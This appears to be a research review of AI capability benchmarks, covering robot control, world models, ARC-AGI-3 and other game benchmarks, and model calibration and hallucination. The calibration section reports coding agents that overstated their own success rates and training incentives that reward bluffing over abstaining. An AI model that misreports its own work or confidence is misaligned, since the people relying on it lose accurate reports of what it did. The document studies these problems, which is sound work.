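Most of the failures that Sharrock and colleagues describe had little to do with predicting how objects move. When the robot could travel only four metres at a time, models kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, even when walls were in the way. When the recipient had left his marked position, people noticed and asked where he was every time, but no model did. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of a bag, lost track of where it was and gave up.

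*Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding and control separately in simulations of a car, a drone and a robot arm. In the first part, a reference agent steered while the model answered questions, so the model's control errors couldn't affect what it saw. In the second, the model issued the movement commands. GPT-5-mini had the best overall score, 39.6 out of 100. With the robot arm, it scored 86 on questions about physical properties and constraints, 52 on questions about time, 47 on questions about space and only 12 on controlling the arm.

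Sohn and colleagues conclude that spatial and temporal reasoning are the main bottleneck. Part of this apparent weakness may come from the scoring, because a numerical answer that is off by 1%, such as 10.1 metres for a distance of 10 metres, gets no points even though it is accurate enough for most purposes. The score of 12 for control is also hard to interpret, since a model may understand how a drawer works but have no practice at producing the commands that close it.

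More recent models do much better at controlling robot arms, at least when they can practise. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 18 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as inserting a key, pouring liquid and stacking blocks. After each failed attempt, the model could revise its code and notes and try again, for up to 17 rounds, but the model itself didn't change. The table's first-attempt score averages three initial runs per task and includes partial credit.

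| Model | First-attempt score (maximum 1) | Tasks solved out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.37 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.18 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.28 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.12 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.03 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.01 | 1 |

All six models used the same robot interface, so motors and sensors can't explain why some did better. But OpenAI's models had up to 30 minutes to revise their work between attempts, while the Claude models had ten.

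Li and colleagues counted a task as solved after one success and didn't test whether the model could repeat it. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Astra on six tasks, they froze the model's files after six rounds and rearranged the objects. The files then led to success in 25 of 60 trials. Practice did help Astra, which succeeded in 15 of 36 later attempts when it kept its records from earlier rounds, compared with 3 of 36 when it had to start afresh each time.

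Li and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on 17 public tests to find out which abilities help. Spatial reasoning scores correlated most strongly with first-attempt results, while perception scores correlated most strongly with the level a model eventually reached and with recovery from failure. Coding scores had the weakest correlation. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on two coding tests but solved only one robot task.

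It makes sense that a model needs spatial reasoning to plan a movement and perception to see why it failed. But six models are very few. The three strongest correlations were all 0.94, and the formula for comparing two rankings of six models shows how little separates that from a perfect match:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (6 × 35)

If two neighbouring models swap places, the sum of the squared rank differences is 2 and ρ is 0.94. Li and colleagues also calculated 20 correlations, one for each pairing of four abilities with five outcomes, so the exact pattern could easily change with a few more models. They call the analysis exploratory.

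### Would learning from video solve the problem?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that AI systems need a world model, an internal model that predicts how their surroundings will change. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a design that learns to predict an abstract description of what it will observe instead of every pixel. The exact movement of each leaf on a tree is unpredictable and usually irrelevant, so trying to predict it wastes computation. V-JEPA applies this design to video. Others expect general multimodal models to learn physics without this design as companies train them with more data and computation.

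V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4%, which is strong evidence for LeCun's approach. The advantage disappeared on IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes and moving cameras. V-JEPA 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 0.3 points apart on the held-out set, far less than the margin of error for 344 videos. Bordes and colleagues suggest that video models struggle to remember objects that stay hidden for longer.

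A video model might also contain knowledge that its predictions don't reveal. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a probe on a large version of V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible events about 58% of the time. A similar probe correctly identified which of four visual appearances a video had in about 98% of cases. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports results between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. Video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and similar models, so LeCun's design had no clear advantage over learning to generate video.

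The argument for general multimodal models is that some have improved quickly. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on DominoBench's deciding person rose by 16 points, the score on Humanity's Sixth Sense's questions about objects and space rose from 26.3% to 53.6%, and the number of robot tasks solved rose from 1 to 15. These gains don't show that greater scale was responsible, since OpenAI may also have changed the training data or methods. Newer general models also don't always get better at physical prediction, since Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than Claude Opus 4.1 on DominoBench.

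Sohn and colleagues argue against relying on scale because GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5 overall, 39.6 to 36.0, and they call for explicit world modelling. Their evidence is weak. In the driving simulation, GPT-5 did better than GPT-5-mini on the questions and lost only because of its control score. The whole benchmark has just 58 control tasks, and each model attempts each task once, so a few lucky runs could have decided which model scored higher.

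Another option is to give a model a simulator instead of relying on it to learn one. *PhysMind* describes a method that turns a video into a small simulation that can be run, without further training. The method got both videos right in 27.1% of the Physion++ pairs, which is 4.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 but only slightly better than guessing.

None of these studies tests a video-trained world model and a leading multimodal model from late 2026 on the same task. DominoBench requires written answers, which V-JEPA can't produce on its own, and the multimodal scores on IntPhys 2 come from much older models. Testing GPT-6 Astra on IntPhys 2 would be an easy way to start making that comparison.

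## Can AI models learn an unfamiliar game or environment by acting in it?

Within six months, AI models went from failing almost completely at small, unfamiliar puzzle games to playing them with roughly human efficiency. In March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning. But models still improve only modestly with practice at longer games, and slow reasoning puts them at a disadvantage in games that run in real time.

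A year earlier, this ability clearly lagged. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), which introduced a test based on text adventure games, noted that success on static knowledge tests didn't always carry over to interactive settings.

### What an unfamiliar game demands

The earlier ARC-AGI puzzles came with worked examples from which the solver could infer a rule. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to produce that evidence themselves by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities this requires:

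- Exploration: trying actions to obtain information that nobody provides.
- Modelling: turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- Goal-setting: working out what counts as success from very little feedback.
- Planning and execution: choosing actions that lead to the goal, and changing course when new information appears.

ARC Prize's designers made all 135 games by hand. The games rely on basic notions, such as objects and simple shapes, and avoid cultural knowledge that a model could have learned from text. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of numbers, each representing one of 16 colours, and a set of legal actions at each step. Nobody tells it which cells form an object, what the rules are or how to win, and the actions have uninformative names such as ACTION3.

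The game cd82, which has six levels, shows how the four abilities fit together:

1. The player tries the actions and finds that ACTION3 rotates a container and ACTION5 dips it in paint.
2. The player notices that the container's orientation determines which side gets painted.
3. The player guesses that a pattern in the top-left corner is the target.
4. The player turns the container, dips it and compares the result with the target, and keeps going until they match.
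5. The next level begins, and the player has to apply what worked before.

Each step is simple, but skipping one can make the others useless. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that ACTION3 rotated the container, and by its sixth it had detected the paint. It never inferred that it should use rotation and paint together to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

### How ARC Prize scores an agent

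Solving a game by trying everything would take little intelligence, so ARC Prize counts actions. It compares the agent with people who had never seen the game before. Under the rule it published with the test in March 2026, the score for a completed level is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An agent that completes a level in the same number of actions as the human baseline scores 100%. The score falls to 63% at 1.26 times as many actions, 25% at twice as many, and 1% at ten times as many. An agent that never completes the level scores zero. ARC Prize combines the scores for all levels and games into one percentage.

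The combined score doesn't show how often an agent succeeded. An agent could score 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on 63% of the material and failing the rest. Very low scores are easier to interpret. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% would correspond to finishing every level with about 15 times as many actions as the baseline, but the replays show that it and Claude Opus 4.7 failed many levels.

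The human baseline is also stricter than it sounds. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two people without special training solved each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. The agents do have one disadvantage, because they aren't told that the number of actions matters.

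### The rise in 2026

ARC Prize takes its official scores from a "semi-private" set of games that it hasn't published. The best score at launch in March was 0.51%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, the model behind the July jump, solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline. It translated what it saw into algebra and, in one case, wrote its own equations for reflections. Models had still solved only six of the 25 public games by then.

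GPT-6 Astra went further, writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the current state and planning moves. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### Three ways the earlier models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the models' reasoning to find out why spring scores were so low. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

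Most often, a model understood what a single action did but not how the game worked, as in cd82. In another game, cn04, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered by its 23rd step that it should rotate a shape and then place it. It then wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was mistaking changes in the top row for signs of progress.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. In their reasoning, they mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many others. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The model inferred how the whole game worked from a superficial resemblance, and wasted its actions on moves that would have made sense only in the other game.

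Finally, some models won a level without learning how the game worked. In ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets to fill them. In ar25, the same model correctly recognised mirrored movement by its fourth step. On the second level, it found that it could move the mirror's axis, but it then invented rules about punching holes.

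Claude Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't commit to it. In ar25, for example, it named the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct, because it returned no reasoning in the standard test. ARC Prize had to prompt the model to describe its thinking in separate runs that didn't count towards the official score. The model may have approached the games somewhat differently without that prompt.

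### Was the harness to blame?

OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued instead that much of the confusion came from how the official harness managed the model's memory.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. A model still working on a level after 50 actions could no longer see how the level began.

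OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the model's reasoning from turn to turn and replacing the deletions with compaction, which summarizes the model's history when it grows too long. OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it generated a sixth as much text. With OpenAI's harness, it solved all six levels of cd82, where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

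OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model and on games anyone can look at in advance. The result was plausible but needed independent confirmation. ARC Prize provided it in September by running GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table shows the scores and the total cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

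| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With more reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions to solve a game, which made the runs cheaper. More reasoning also raised the score a lot with the Standard harness but barely changed it with the Provider Adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none".

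That last result is odd if preserved reasoning is the main reason for the improvement, since a model at that setting presumably has little private reasoning to preserve. A better record of its earlier observations and actions may matter more. If so, extra reasoning with the Standard harness might partly make up for lost memory by helping the model rediscover what it had lost. Scores with only one of the two settings switched on would help settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published any.

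### Which score is the right one?

After Astra's launch, a score of 99.9% spread, usually next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison, which mixes two harnesses. On ARC Prize's own harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

ARC Prize gives every model the same simple harness to make each model's shortcomings easier to see and to prevent companies from gaining an advantage through software built around their own models. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize also argues that a future system with general intelligence shouldn't need outside help to solve new tasks.

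OpenAI replies that no harness is neutral, because even a generic one involves choices about memory that may suit one company's models better than another's. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it tests them under conditions that are rare in actual use. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepted part of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he calls different settings for different companies "a potential parity issue", but acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results side by side.

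The Standard harness is better for comparing models. Scores on it rose eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which shows that OpenAI's models improved even without the Provider Adapter. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because it lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as human testers could, and gives it no information about the games. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter is therefore good evidence that it can learn games of this kind when it has an ordinary working memory. Its score fell to 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is good evidence that it is still much worse at deciding for itself what it needs to write down.

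Other harnesses help in more substantial ways. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model first decide which parts of the grid are objects, then write the game's rules as a program. The model checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far and uses the program to plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

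ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores, and they overstate the method's performance because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, with a different Claude model or at a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Still, the size of the gain suggests that models released before Claude Opus 5 could already write and test rules for many of these games but didn't do so systematically on their own. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia let Claude Opus 5 clear every level.

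### How unfamiliar are the games now?

ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games unpublished, but it published the format and 25 example games in March. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after that. Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring, finding rules and correcting itself, without seeing the semi-private games. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

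Witness is a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

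A model that states the rules before its first move has recognised the type of game rather than learned the rules by acting. That can be useful, and people do it too, since anyone who has played many video games will find a new one easier. But it makes the ARC-AGI-3 score a less certain guide to how a model would handle an environment unlike any it has practised on. Ning's result could have other explanations, since it covers only one test and can't show what was in Anthropic's training data. It also predates GPT-6 Astra.

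### Do models improve with practice?

An ARC-AGI-3 game tests whether an agent can work out simple rules quickly. In a new job, an employee often gets the rules on the first day and then takes months to become good at applying them. Epoch AI tests something closer to this slower kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives.

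The agents get the rulebook and repeatedly play the same five-day segment of the game, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. They can take notes, and they know that only the last games count. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives per game, and the best human player achieved all of them. The game uses cards and text, so poor vision is not a major obstacle.

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a board game 30 times in a row and showed no improvement. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started out better.

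Much of the problem was fatigue, a mechanic in which each point removes a card from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and lasts about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 points and lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and lasted 7.7 rounds, which closed only a quarter of the gap in rounds between random and expert play. They rushed towards objectives before dealing with the animals and obstacles that were draining their decks.

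The models also explored too little. Before each game, a player chooses a deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) give 32 types of deck. With 24 practice games, an agent could have tried many of them without lowering its final score. Each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games, and some used nothing else. Claude Opus 4.8 tried about a fifth to a quarter as many decks as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1, so exploration didn't improve with newer models.

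A strategy guide by an experienced player at first helped the agents complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. This suggests the agents had trouble acting on good advice as well as taking good notes.

By autumn, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that frontier models now did better on average than the median person and occasionally matched the best. The human results come from 13 people, each allowed ten games under conditions close to the agents'. GPT-6 Astra at first got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Epoch then banned the card.

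Banning the card makes sense for a test of broad skill, but it also removes an impressive piece of learning. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its potential, and the best human player relied on it too. Practice is partly for finding unusually strong strategies like this one. With the ban, the scores better reflect how well a model manages fatigue and travel, but they reveal less about how well it searches for tricks.

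A high score doesn't by itself show learning, since a model may simply be good at the game from the start. Epoch therefore lets a model play ten games and compares its result with a separate run of only two games, in which the model has to score well immediately. In both cases, the better of the last two games counts:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games without practice

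In July, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. Models have begun to learn from practice, but a gain of 2 or 3 objectives out of 21 is small for eight extra games, which would take a person 16 to 32 hours.

Epoch's setup may underestimate what models can do. Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. It recommended making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. As in the similar disagreement over ARC-AGI-3's harness, the test shows how well models do by themselves, but not how well they could do with a setup designed to help them.

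### Slay the Spire and Pokémon

Many commercial games are long and require many choices. In Slay the Spire, a player fights a series of enemies with a deck of cards, adds new cards along the way and chooses a route. One playthrough involves hundreds of decisions, and a bad card chosen early can cause a defeat much later.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen published results from SpireClimb, a benchmark based on Slay the Spire and its sequel. Frontier models could barely beat Slay the Spire a few months earlier. They now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest.

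The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that, according to the developers, people win 16% of their games at the lowest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2. That figure probably includes many beginners and casual players, so a model with a higher win rate hasn't necessarily overtaken good players.

The same article describes AgenticSTS, a research project that tested how much memory matters to an agent playing the sequel. For each decision, the harness writes a new prompt from fixed instructions, the currently valid actions, the relevant rules, summaries of earlier games and a library of tactical advice, rather than giving the agent a growing log of its past actions. At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 out of 10 games without the optional memory layers and 6 with the library.

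Ten games per version are too few to establish that the library helped. If the library made no difference, a gap of three or more wins would occur by chance more than a third of the time. However, agents that kept learning between games reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while those that didn't reached only levels 2 to 4, which also suggests a benefit.

Success at Slay the Spire is weaker evidence of learning from scratch than success at ARC-AGI-3, because Slay the Spire is popular and players have written a great deal about it. OpenAI notes that the sequel came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff and that the model beat one of the sequel's randomised daily challenges. But knowledge of the original would have helped, since both games require building a deck and fighting with cards.

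Pokémon is an even more familiar game, so the models' long struggle with it is surprising. The forum post *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to finish it. GPT-5.6 Sol later completed Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only screenshots. A model can know from its training data which towns to visit and which opponents to expect and still get lost in a cave, so the game tests vision, navigation and memory more than the ability to discover rules.

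Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon but scored only 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences between the two tests partly explain the gap. A player can waste thousands of moves and still finish Pokémon, while ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves heavily, and the two harnesses gave the model very different support. The Pokémon harness had also changed since the earlier attempts. A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that Claude Opus 4.7 could enter longer sequences of button presses in a single turn, so comparing its turn count with those of earlier models exaggerates its progress.

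### Games that don't wait

In all of these games, from cd82 to Pokémon, a model can think for any length of time before it acts. Many real situations keep changing while the model thinks, so a delay can affect the outcome. For example, if a model reasons for ten seconds before each move in a game that runs at 60 frames per second, 600 frames pass before it responds.

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested models on six popular games, including Super Mario Bros., which runs in real time. According to their conference slides, *Lmgame Bench*, models do badly without a special harness because they misread images, repeat mistakes and respond slowly. Delays are worst for reasoning models. The ability that raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the Standard harness could therefore lower its score in a real-time game.

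One way to handle time pressure is to divide the work between two language models. Stanford SALT Lab did this with AgileThinker, an agent it built for its Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of timed games. One model plans at length while the other reacts quickly, and the fast model can read the slow one's unfinished reasoning as it appears. When the games were demanding and time was short, AgileThinker did much better than agents that used only one model.

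Better memory can also reduce delays, because a model that remembers its earlier conclusions has less to work out before each move. TNW reports that on ARC-AGI-3 games GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. That is a large improvement for a turn-based puzzle, but the model may still be far too slow for a real-time game like Super Mario.

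## Do AI models know when they are likely to be wrong?

AI models now estimate how often they are right more realistically than they did in 2024, but they haven't become consistently better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Both abilities were weak during the 2024–2025 wave of reasoning models. In one study, coding agents built on leading models of late 2025 succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks. When the same models reviewed the finished work, their average estimates of the chance of success ranged from 61% to 77%.

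An unreliable model can still be useful if it warns people which answers are likely to be wrong. If a model gets a tenth of its answers wrong and flags those answers, a person only has to check the flagged ones. Without the flags, the person has to check every answer or accept the errors.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, researchers ask a model how confident it is in each answer and sort the answers into bins, such as all those with 80% to 90% confidence. They then compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

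calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

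The Brier score reflects both abilities:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. If a model's true chance of being right is p, it gets its best expected score by stating exactly p, and overstating or understating its confidence makes that expected score worse.

Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence, which is the same for right and wrong answers, can't help anyone find its mistakes. The table compares it with two other invented models that are also right 70% of the time.

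| Invented model | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Says 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and is right at those rates | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Says 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Anyone who noticed the pattern could find all of the last model's errors, even though it looks very overconfident and has the worst Brier score.

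### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known evidence of overconfidence during the wave comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Models gave an answer and a confidence level, and every model had a calibration error above 70%. At launch, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* reported errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

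The way the organisers chose questions made the models look worse. They sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. A model with sensible confidence on ordinary exams would therefore seem overconfident on this one. But the questions were extremely hard, and the models could have lowered their confidence accordingly.

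Later models had smaller calibration errors. The August 2025 figures below are from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and the February 2026 figures are Scale AI's as given in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column uses the fact that a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
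| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Most accurate model | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| August 2025 | Model with the lowest calibration error | 20% | 34% | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% | 96% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 80% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 81% |

A model that stated 96% confidence on every question would get exactly the same scores as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's improvement on the launch models may come entirely from answering more questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro must have stated lower confidence, but the three leaders of February 2026 were all worse calibrated than the best model of August 2025.

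Calibration errors on this exam will tend to shrink as accuracy rises, whether or not self-assessment improves. By August 2026, the highest accuracy listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. At that accuracy, a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only 44.5%.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from errors in the exam's answer key, which can make a rightly confident model look overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's own team partly replicated this finding. Rabanser and colleagues saw this effect on τ-bench, the customer-service test. When they removed the faulty tasks, the agents' calibration improved more noticeably than any other part of their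 reliability.

### Do reasoning models admit that they can't answer?

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In April 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates for its reasoning models o1 (16%), o3 (33%) and o4-mini (48%) on PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1 (59% compared with 47%), so part of the increase in its hallucination rate came from attempting more questions.

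GPT-5-thinking-mini, from August 2025, declined to answer much more often than OpenAI's previous small reasoning model, o4-mini, and gave about a third as many wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

Some questions have no good answer, however much a model knows. A user might ask how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer and others leave out necessary information. The researchers made some of them by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, points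 out the problem or asks for the missing fact.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved, and they often invented the missing information. Raising the reasoning limit of one of them, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but it abstained no more often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Higher reasoning effort had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

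Both reasoning models in the main comparison learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, not by reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that the failure is partly in how models respond to doubt, which should be easier to change than having no doubt at all. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

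These results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The strongest reasoning model tested was o1, and the automatic grader, a small model, agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

### Does training reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how errors can arise before any reasoning training. A language model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper proves that the model's error rate at this stage will be at least roughly double the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

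Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

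Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive. In DeepSeek's recipe, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so each correct guess makes the model more likely to guess instead of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

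p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model scores higher on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below the threshold t. The penalty for t = 0.75 is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 60% chance of being right | Expected score, 80% chance of being right |
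| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The rule would reverse the ranking of OpenAI's two small models on SimpleQA. Ordinary grading puts o4-mini ahead, 24 to 22. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. (OpenAI didn't tell the models about any such penalty, so they might have answered differently if it had.)

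The argument about incentives is convincing within its limits, and the drop in abstention after Tülu 3's last training stage fits it. But Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new rule to see whether it hallucinated less. Better test scoring also might not be enough, because companies train models on human ratings too, and these can reward bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this incentive, noting that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one.

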